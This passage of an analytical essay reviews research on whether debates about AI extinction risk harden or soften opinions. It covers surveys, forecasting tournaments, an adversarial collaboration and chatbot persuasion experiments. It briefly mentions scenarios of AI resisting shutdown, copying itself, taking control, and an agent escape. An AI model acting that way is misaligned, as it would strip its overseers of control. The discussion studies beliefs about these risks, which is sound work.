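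If the hardening position were right, people with low first estimates would lower them and people with high first estimates would raise them. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's first estimates and who moved. Only six people, 7% of the group, lowered their estimates, and they may not all have arrived as sceptics. The study could have missed some hardening, though. It would not have recorded a fall from 18% to 6%, because both figures lie in the same range, and a sample of 89 has only about an even chance of detecting a weak correlation of 0.2.

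The audience also included few people who rejected the warning to begin with. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only about six people did not. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement. People who dismiss the idea rarely attend a talk with that title, so the result is informative about listeners who were already worried but provides very little evidence about committed sceptics. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk had not impressed them, the true rise was smaller.

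The two sides also didn't get equal time. Kestin put the objections as questions and Soares answered them, so nobody on stage had the job of arguing that Soares was wrong. In the AI Impacts survey, the rebuttals went unanswered, and estimates mostly fell. Perhaps people tend to move towards whichever side gets to answer the other. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that, and neither shows what happens when both sides can reply.

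Soares also co-wrote the paper that reports how well his talk persuaded people, and he leads an organisation that wants the public to take the danger seriously. Listeners could easily guess which answer he hoped for. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. In their favour, they published a breakdown that includes a less flattering result.

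### Newcomers and self-described experts

That breakdown divides listeners by how much they said they had heard about the extinction argument before the event.

| Heard before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

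Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to their estimates. Afterwards, people who knew more about it tended to give lower estimates than people who knew less. As in the nanotechnology experiment, this new gap is not attitude polarization in the strict sense, because the groups did not disagree to begin with.

The fall among experts comes from two people, who probably moved down by one range each, and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the question about language models learning from human writing, but two people are too few to show this. The rest of the pattern is firmer. The share who moved up drops from 60% to 39% to 22% across the first three rows, and the simplest explanation is that people learn little from an argument they already know.

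Another possible explanation is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Listeners who found the talk startling may have concluded that they had known very little, while those who were unmoved may have felt that they already knew the arguments. Either reaction would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. Asking the question before the event would have prevented this.

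Listeners also became more confident in their estimates. Their average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. The rise was largest, at 0.8 points, among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares treat greater confidence as a sign that people had really revised their beliefs. It may be, but it can also be a sign that opinions are hardening. If Druckman and Bolsen are right that a clear first opinion affects how people judge later facts, some of these newcomers may have become harder for a sceptic to persuade. Kestin and Soares did not survey listeners again, so nobody knows whether the estimates or the confidence lasted.

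In the 2023 Munk Debate, two speakers argued each side, and the share of the audience who considered AI an existential threat fell from 67% to the low sixties. The voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so the result gives only a net change, which may reflect who replied.

### Four months of argument

An hour may be too short for anyone to absorb the other side's case. The Forecasting Research Institute gave opponents much longer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The institute gave participants incentives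 to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four months "neither side materially moved the other's views." The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Both figures date from before most people had used a chatbot, so they are best read as a record of how far apart the groups were then.

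Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their view when there is little chance of an embarrassing correction, as with a forecast for 2100. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

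The second finding suggests a distorted picture of the other side. The first is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will be manageable in the 2020s and lethal by the 2070s would reasonably make those forecasts. People can also disagree for a long time without bias if they trust different sources or hold different background beliefs.

Results since then have not shown which group to believe. The specialists and the superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

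Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation for the lack of movement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the extinction argument before and could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant complained that none of the specialists had substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said that team discussions had tailed off. If these critics were right, a smaller group of well-informed people with more time should have converged.

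### Eleven sceptics and eleven believers

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

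The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

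The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy.

| Chance of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
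| Average | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' median estimates moved about five percentage points closer, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

Most of the six did not credit their opponents for the change. Three said they were reassured because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The last had come to think it more likely that AI would take control without wiping people out. This lowered the estimate only because the definition excluded disempowerment, so by the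 broader measure that Kestin and Soares used, this person may not have become more optimistic.

Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part, so they could not separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of that spring's dramatic developments in AI. The news may have mattered, since both groups' averages fell by similar proportions, about 15% among the sceptics and 16% among the concerned. Parallel updating would produce this pattern if events had reassured everyone to the same degree. With 11 people in each group, however, one or two high estimates can shift an average a long way.

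### A gap that lasts is not a gap that grows

In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps did not converge much, but they did not polarize either. No concerned participant became more worried, and of the 15 people who really changed their estimates, 11 moved towards the other camp and four moved away from it. These two projects are therefore not proof that arguing about AI pushes people further apart.

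The results give little support to the parallel-updating position either, since dozens of hours of argument moved people so little. But the sceptics in 2023 were not representative of sceptics in general. All of them had already heard the extinction argument at length in the 2022 tournament. The institute chose them because they still put the risk below 1%, so anyone the arguments had persuaded to go higher would not have qualified.

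Small movement is also normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars with rival theories in various fields. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One scholar objected to the question, saying that "scientists' priors are not relevant for science".

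The AI project tested whether the two camps understood each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each camp's account of the opposing case closely matched what its opponents wrote. For instance, both camps listed the sceptical argument that killing every human would be very hard. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants and one sceptic were not, and some thought their opponents had misunderstood them. Repeating an argument is a modest test of understanding, but Alexander's explanation still looks much weaker than it did after the tournament.

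### What kept the camps apart

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

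One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and the lack of one by 2030 would reassure the concerned. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

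Arithmetic explains part of this apparent stubbornness. Someone whose beliefs are consistent cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because their possible future estimates, weighted by probability, must average to their present one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery. If the discovery would lower the estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise the estimate to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. The sceptics' expected movement therefore had to be tiny, though an actual alarming discovery could still move them a lot.

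Whether an event would bring the two sides closer depends on how they interpret it. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that two people can imagine different events behind the same forecasting question. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried participant might picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic might picture something harmless that only technically met the definition. LeCun's reaction to the escape of OpenAI's agents somewhat resembles the sceptic's interpretation.

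The two camps also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about how research on giving AI the right goals would turn out, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, however neat. A debater could therefore answer every doubt in one camp without changing the other's views, even if everyone reasoned well.

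The camps agreed on some things. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They differed mainly on speed. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

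The disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals when a cleverer species arrived. Arguments about AI systems do not easily change either assumption, because neither came from studying AI.

The sceptics in this project also did not think the danger was trivial. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one of them wrote. Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Two people can therefore largely agree on what to do despite very different estimates of extinction risk, and a poll of only their estimates would make them look like opponents.

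One of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. That could mean people follow their friends out of group loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign of new evidence, but they did not test which explanation is right.

These estimates are more than three years old, and at least one disagreement has changed since. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did on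 the mathematics olympiad. The new results suggest that people who disagree about extinction no longer necessarily disagree about how quickly AI will improve in the next few years. They do not show that one side persuaded the other, because the new survey asked different questions and was not an exercise in persuasion.

### Sceptical experts and unfamiliar arguments

If the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the extinction argument well, they may have been unusual, because most sceptical experts may never have studied it. Field (2025) argues something similar in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, based on a survey of 111 people who work on AI. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers.

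Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of the subject. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. It refers to the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, which underlies the second step of the extinction argument. People who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

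Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for only about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The safety researchers in the survey presumably learned the terms for their work, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded Field's research.

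Other evidence counts against Field's explanation. At Harvard, people who had heard a great deal about the argument arrived no more worried than those who had heard a little. The 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the project and learned to state the case for concern, but their views barely changed. Ignorance may explain why some experts dismiss the argument quickly, but not why well-informed sceptics remain unconvinced.

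Field also tested whether reading could change experts' minds. Each person rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. In one, the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell explained the problem of giving AI the right goals. The others were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but no passage had a statistically significant effect.

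This is not enough evidence for Field's suggestion that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defending them. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large. The passages took less than five minutes to read. None offered a rebuttal, and the nine statements did not include an extinction estimate, so the survey cannot show whether hearing both sides brings experts closer together or pushes them apart.

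The worldviews may be less distinct than Field suggests. In one, AI is a tool that people can control, and in the other it is an agent that they cannot. Field inferred them from correlations between answers, which would look much the same if experts' views were spread along a line between the two. Of the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. An expert who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated does not fit neatly into either camp and might respond to both sides of a debate.

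### Forecasts, facts and values on a podcast

Many experts explain their views in public, though few spend eight weeks discussing them with opponents. Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026, and broke each argument into its premises, including unstated ones. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 in between. They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, giving 9,182 pairs.

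In 82% of the pairs on extinction, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships, where many apparent opponents were talking about different things. The dispute over extinction is thus unusually direct, though it is rarely about present facts. Facts made up about 39% of the premises in these arguments but only 19% of the basic disagreements.

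LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, two of the guests who disagreed most, illustrate this. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects capable systems to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, with good AI systems helping to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and changing themselves, and thinks humanity gets no second chance if one escapes control. Across the podcast, optimists tended to describe AI as something people design, and pessimists as something whose behaviour emerges in ways its makers cannot foresee.

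Koçak and colleagues used language models to find and classify the disagreements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none that were invented. But the guests of one podcast are not a cross-section of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Many of the paired speakers had never spoken to each other, and the study describes how far apart the sides were without measuring whether anybody changed their mind.

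Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that evidence can narrow disputes over forecasts and causes, at least for onlookers who have not made up their minds. They note that the adversarial collaboration also traced the disagreement more to forecasts and causes than to moral values. But the collaboration found that learning the answer to even one of the best questions that will be settled by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. A disagreement can be about facts that nobody will know for decades, and until then neither side can say much in a debate that the other has to accept.

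## When opposing arguments harden views and when they soften them

The experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration argued for eight weeks without hardening their views, and most of the Harvard listeners who changed their estimates moved towards the speaker's position. But both exchanges were civil, and a defender of the hardening position could say that people harden their views only under harsher conditions. Hardening might depend on how deeply a person holds a view, how hostile the opposing message is, and whether the person expects to face an opponent. Recent experiments bear on all three conditions, but none concerned AI extinction.

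### Arguments about what each person cares about most

Researchers usually pick an experiment's topic themselves, so their samples mix people who care passionately about it with people who hardly care. In *Confronting Core Issues* (*American Political Science Review*, 2025), Velez and Liu let participants pick the topic instead. Velez explains in *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to give Taber and Lodge's theory of motivated reasoning its "most generous possible test".

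Each participant wrote a sentence stating their position on a political issue they cared about deeply. The language model GPT-3 turned the sentence into a statement that the participant could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and wrote arguments for and against it on the spot. Participants chose 66 topics, and none accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

In the first of Velez and Liu's five experiments, 1,782 people read four arguments for their own view, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts about every argument. Some participants were told to judge only whether the arguments were true. Others were told not to worry about accuracy and to consider how the arguments fitted their existing beliefs, an instruction that should have encouraged bias.

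People responded in a biased way. About 9% of comments were dismissive among those who read only supporting arguments, compared with 25% among those who read only opposing ones. But their views did not harden, as agreement with their own statement was practically the same in every group. The only clear change in certainty was a fall of 0.9 points out of 100 among people who read both sides with their own beliefs in mind, compared with similar people who read only supporting arguments.

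This first result is weaker than it looks. About 70% of participants had already given the highest possible certainty before they read anything, so the experiment had little chance of detecting hardening, though it could easily detect softening.

### Strong views and weak ones

In the second experiment, 1,313 people answered questions about the issue they cared about most and a minor issue they followed without having a strong opinion. A week later, they came back to read arguments about both. The last two rows of the table compare people who read both sides with people who read only supporting arguments.

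| | Most important issue | Minor issue |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with own position (1–7) | 6.76 | 5.03 |
| Average certainty (0–100) | 96 | 65 |
| Had held the view for more than four years | 76% | 41% |
| Gave the same agreement rating a week later | 81% | 44% |
| How much stronger they rated supporting arguments (1–7) | 2.69 | 0.46 |
| Change in certainty, if told to be accurate (1–9) | −0.18 | −0.39 |
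| Change in certainty, if told to consider their beliefs (1–9) | −0.05 | −0.10 |

People judged arguments with far more bias on the issue they cared about most. Even on that issue, hearing both sides made them slightly less certain when they were trying to be accurate, and made no clear difference when they were not. Their certainty fell more on the minor issue, but that difference could be due to chance. These results fit Little's suggestion that wanting to keep an opinion weakens the effect of evidence but does not easily reverse it.

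Velez and Liu used a longer and more forceful message in a third experiment, with 2,000 people. Some participants read a passionate but civil paragraph, written by GPT-3, against the view they had named. On average, they agreed with that view 0.51 points less than people who read an unrelated text, although their certainty did not differ. The drop was 0.43 points larger in the most politically knowledgeable third than in the least knowledgeable third. This is the reverse of what Taber and Lodge's theory predicts, as they had found the most polarization among knowledgeable students.

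### What a hostile tone changed

For the fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, Velez and Liu told the model to write an emotional attack on what each person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". The researchers also replaced the old questions with two seven-point measures that left more room for scores to rise. One asked how willing people were to defend their position in public, for instance in an interview. The other asked which hardships they would accept for it, from a longer list that included ending a friendship and going to jail.

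A fifth experiment, with 1,922 people, compared hostile and civil messages directly. The table shows how people who read each message differed from people who read an unrelated text.

| | Willingness to defend the view | Willingness to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile message, fourth experiment | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Hostile message, fifth experiment | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Civil message, fifth experiment | −0.22 | +0.09 |

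The differences of −0.02 and +0.09 are small enough to be due to chance, while the other four are statistically significant. Velez and Liu conclude that vitriolic arguments against a deeply held view polarize people, but civil ones do not.

That summary is reasonable, but the contrast between hostile and civil messages is less certain than the separate results suggest. In the fifth experiment, their effects on willingness to bear costs differed by only 0.11 points, which could be chance. Their effects on willingness to defend the view differed by 0.20 points, which probably isn't chance, but that was because the civil message reduced willingness while the hostile one had no effect. Given the margin of error, the civil message could also have raised willingness to bear costs by up to about 0.23 points.

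These measures also record how hard people would fight for a view, not how likely they think it is to be true. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 45% might read an insulting rebuttal, keep the same estimate and become more willing to join a protest. Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply respond to aggression with aggression, without reasoning their way to a preferred conclusion.

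Participants also read the hostile messages without any defence of their own view, whereas the audience at a heated debate would hear both. Hearing an ally might calm a listener who feels insulted, or might give them better reasons to hold their view more firmly.

### Opinions and feelings in polite exchanges

Civil exchanges can change what people think about an issue, how they feel about those who disagree, or both. Four recent experiments measured these two effects separately.

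*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 469 Americans argued with a chatbot about a political issue, some for their own view and some against it. The chatbot always took the other side, in either a combative or a collaborative style. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes a study in which 203 students defended their own or the opposing view, either in writing or in an online debate with another student. Students earned more if judges thought they had argued well and sincerely held the view they were defending.

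The other two studies gave chatbots more specific instructions. Walter (2025, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*) instructed a chatbot to draw people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine. Of the 811 participants, some talked to this chatbot for up to six minutes and the rest talked to a neutral one. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them.

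The table gives a main result from each. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Study | Exchange | Opinion on the issue | Feelings towards opponents | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Defending one's own view against a chatbot | Moved 0.43 SD further towards the other side than after an essay | Improved 0.33 SD more than after an essay (borderline) | Feelings had rebounded, on a new topic |
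| Gamba and colleagues | Defending the opposing view in a debate | Moved 0.61 SD towards it | Warmed by 0.26 SD | Both changes remained |
| Gamba and colleagues | Defending the opposing view in writing | Moved 0.91 SD towards it | Warmed by 0.45 SD | Only the change of opinion remained |
| Walter | Talking to a chatbot that argued for the middle | Moved 0.39 points closer to the middle than with a neutral chatbot | No clear change | The change of opinion remained |
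| Kim and colleagues | Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed | No clear change | Warmed by 4.3 points more than with an agreeing chatbot from one's own party | The change had gone |

In the arrangement most like a public argument, people defended their own view against a chatbot that was arguing to win. Zhu and colleagues expected the combative style to entrench people in this group, but found no significant difference between the two styles. Feelings towards opponents improved after both. However, the chatbot opened with phrases such as "No offense, but", which are much milder than the attacks in Velez and Liu's experiments.

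In the chatbot study, arguing against one's own view changed opinions less than defending it did, but in the student study it changed them more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people became less willing to reconsider when they saw an eloquent chatbot defend what they really thought. About 17% of those told to argue against their own view in the chatbot study also failed to do so. The students had 25 minutes to prepare and a reward for sounding sincere, so they may have thought harder about the other side's reasons.

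A debate organiser might therefore shift sceptics' opinions more by asking them to prepare the extinction argument themselves than by having them listen to it. But sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration practised summarising the other side's view and their estimates barely changed, so the shift may be small. Gamba and colleagues also had only 52 people in the writing groups and did not randomly assign students to writing or debate, so their comparison of the two is rough. Their abstract gives the shift in opinion after debating as 0.51 SD, while their results section gives it as 0.61.

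In Walter's first experiment, the gap between liberals and conservatives on Ukraine shrank by 15% when a chatbot gave each side the arguments against its own view. People said they understood those who disagreed with them better, but felt no warmer towards them. Everyone at a debate, however, hears the same speeches. The comparison may also have favoured the chatbot that gave opposing arguments, because the neutral one was instructed to leave people more confident in their opinions.

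In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter tested something closer to two-sided exposure. After 277 people read a list of arguments that included both sides, their views were on average closer to the middle. But Walter had excluded everyone who started exactly in the middle. Some careless second answers would land there, and no one who started there could drift outwards to balance them, so the average could move inwards without any persuasion. The experiment had no comparison group that read nothing, so we can't tell how much of the change was real. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong hardening of views.

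In the same experiment, 275 people were paid to move an opponent towards the middle in a live chat. They moved slightly towards the middle themselves, but came to feel a little worse about the other side and said they understood it less. Someone who argues about AI could similarly end up with a more moderate estimate of extinction risk and a lower opinion of the people they argued with.

### Expecting an opponent

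A listener who thinks a speaker is on the other side may discount the argument before hearing it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people who had first read that ChatGPT might be politically biased were less persuaded by a conversation with it. This is evidence that the warning made people resist persuasion, but not that it hardened their existing views.

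Merely expecting to meet an opponent may also change how people feel about those who disagree with them. Walter had to tell one group in advance that they would be talking to another person. Before the conversation began, this group differed from the others in its feelings towards people who disagreed, its view of how far those people shared its moral values, and its willingness to compromise, but not in its opinions on immigration.

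Kim and colleagues separated the speaker's party from their opinion, which usually go together. They compared the most familiar kind of conversation, in which a member of one's own party agrees, with three others. Before the conversations, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other.

| Chatbot's role | Change in the gap in warmth between the parties | Main reason |
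|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | Cooler feelings towards one's own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

People's own opinions did not clearly change in any of these conversations, so even the expected opponent did not harden them. When Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, the improvement in feelings after talking to that opponent disappeared, but the other two results held up. When they asked again at least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their position.

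*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) also found that a foreign label did not provoke resistance. Participants reported less human-like trust in a chatbot presented as coming from an out-group country, but they did not argue back more, and their positions still moved towards the chatbot's. Their positions moved more slowly on political topics than on others.

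These results suggest that expecting an opponent can weaken persuasion and change feelings, but they do not show that it makes arguments harden people's views instead of persuading them. Most of the evidence comes from studies with chatbots and may understate the effect, because people don't lose standing among friends when they concede a point to a machine.

### Casual listeners, activists and AI developers

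None of these studies tested the extinction argument, so the table below is an inference from their results and what is known about each kind of listener.

| Condition | Casual listener | Committed activist | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the view deeply | Usually not | Yes | Often, but developers disagree about the danger |
| Faces a hostile message | Rarely, because few attacks are aimed at them | Often online, less often at a moderated debate | Often, when critics blame them for the danger |
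| Expects an opponent | Only if they distrust the speaker or see the issue as partisan | Yes | Yes from a campaigner, less so from a colleague |

A casual listener has little to defend, so a civil debate should mostly leave them less certain or move them towards the stronger argument. An insult aimed at "doomers" or at AI companies may not feel personal to someone who belongs to neither group. Of the conditions that harden views, the one most likely to apply to casual listeners is expecting to hear from an opponent, since many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. That distrust would make an executive's reassurance less persuasive, but there is no reason to think it would make the listener's existing view harder to change.

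Activists who campaign against extinction risk are the most likely to harden their views. They have usually held those views for some time and made sacrifices for them. They also know what the other side will say, so a polite rebuttal may have little effect. But they may feel personally insulted by a contemptuous one, such as LeCun calling Amodei "deluded" for sharing their fear, though this is mild compared with the messages Velez and Liu used. If Velez and Liu's results apply here, activists would become more willing to act on their estimates of the risk, though the estimates themselves may already be too high to rise much.

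For AI developers, the content of the extinction argument may matter as much as its tone. Velez and Liu's hostile messages often accused readers of doing harm. One supporter of free universities, for example, read that they were "devaluing the hard work and sacrifices" of others. Telling developers that their work could kill everyone is a far graver accusation, and some may hear it as an attack even from a calm speaker. Developers who already fear extinction from AI would have less reason to resist the argument, but they might still resent being blamed.

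A warning from a colleague is less likely to sound like an attack. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, other developers heard the extinction argument from someone on their own side. Kim and colleagues' participants, who heard disagreement from their own party, felt less warmly towards the party but did not change their opinions. Developers might likewise think less of their employers but keep the same estimate of extinction risk.

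## How an experiment could tell hardening from noise

An experiment on the extinction argument could distinguish between the four positions, using methods that researchers have tried on other subjects. The closest model is the death penalty experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which recorded people's views in one survey and randomly assigned them something to read in a later one.

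### The design

In the first survey, people type in their estimate of the extinction risk or tick "no idea". They also say how certain they are, how much the issue matters to them, how much they have heard about it and which party they support. The researchers then invite back everyone who answered 10% or less (the sceptics) and everyone who answered 40% or more (the believers). People who ticked "no idea" have no prior view to harden, but a large number of them would be evidence for the weak-attitudes position.

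At least a week later, four groups each read a different text: the extinction argument, a rebuttal, both in random order, or an unrelated text of similar length. A fifth group reads both arguments with party labels. Half of this group is told that leading Democrats accept the warning and leading Republicans accept the rebuttal, and the other half is told the reverse. Swapping the labels shows whether people follow their party or prefer the argument it supports. The researchers would need to find real politicians from each party on each side, or tell participants afterwards that the labels were made up.

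The experiment should randomly assign readings within each camp, so that the groups start out alike. In their gun control experiment, Guess and Coppock sorted people into trios with similar backgrounds and politics, then assigned one member of each trio to each condition. Writing several versions of each argument would also help, because a single text might be unusually good or bad. Everyone gives a new estimate right after reading and another four weeks later.

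### What each position predicts

The table shows how each camp should differ from people in the same camp who read the unrelated text.

| | Hardening | Parallel updating | Weak attitudes | Group loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction argument | Believers rise, sceptics hardly move | Both rise by similar amounts | Both rise | Both may rise a little |
| Rebuttal | Sceptics fall, believers hardly move | Both fall by similar amounts | Both fall | Both may fall a little |
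| Both arguments | Sceptics fall, believers rise | Both move the same way, or neither moves | Both follow whichever argument came last | Little change |
| Both, with party labels | Same as without labels | Arguments have the same effect as without labels | Some people follow the labels for a while | Each party moves towards its leaders' side |
| Four weeks later | The wider gap remains | Part of the shift remains | Most of the shift has gone | The gap between parties remains |

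The third row is the most important test of the hardening position, because only it predicts that the two camps will move in opposite directions after reading the same unlabelled arguments. Parallel updating and weak attitudes are harder to tell apart. The order of the arguments helps distinguish them, as do the answers of the people who read the unrelated text. If those people's answers four weeks later are only weakly related to their first ones, most of them had no settled opinion.

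More than one position could be right. People who were certain at the start might harden while the rest follow the last thing they read, so the first survey has to measure attitude strength. Group loyalty and parallel updating could also both be true. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes an experiment with 48 messages on 24 issues, in which some people learned that Donald Trump or Joe Biden disagreed with the message. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that people treated the leader's opinion and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence.

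To compare the effects of arguments and labels fairly, the experiment needs substantial arguments. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, though urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. One-line arguments might therefore exaggerate the influence of the labels.

### How opinions appear to converge when nobody is persuaded

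Random guessing can make two camps seem to converge, as in the earlier example of an audience tossing coins. Regression to the mean can create the same illusion when people do have opinions. Each answer reflects partly a settled opinion and partly chance, such as a frightening headline that morning. People who answer 60% are more likely to be having an unusually worried day than an unusually calm one, so their next answer will tend to be lower. Sceptics' answers will tend to rise for the same reason.

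If the average and the spread of answers stay the same, the expected size of this drift is easy to work out:

expected second answer = average + correlation × (first answer − average)

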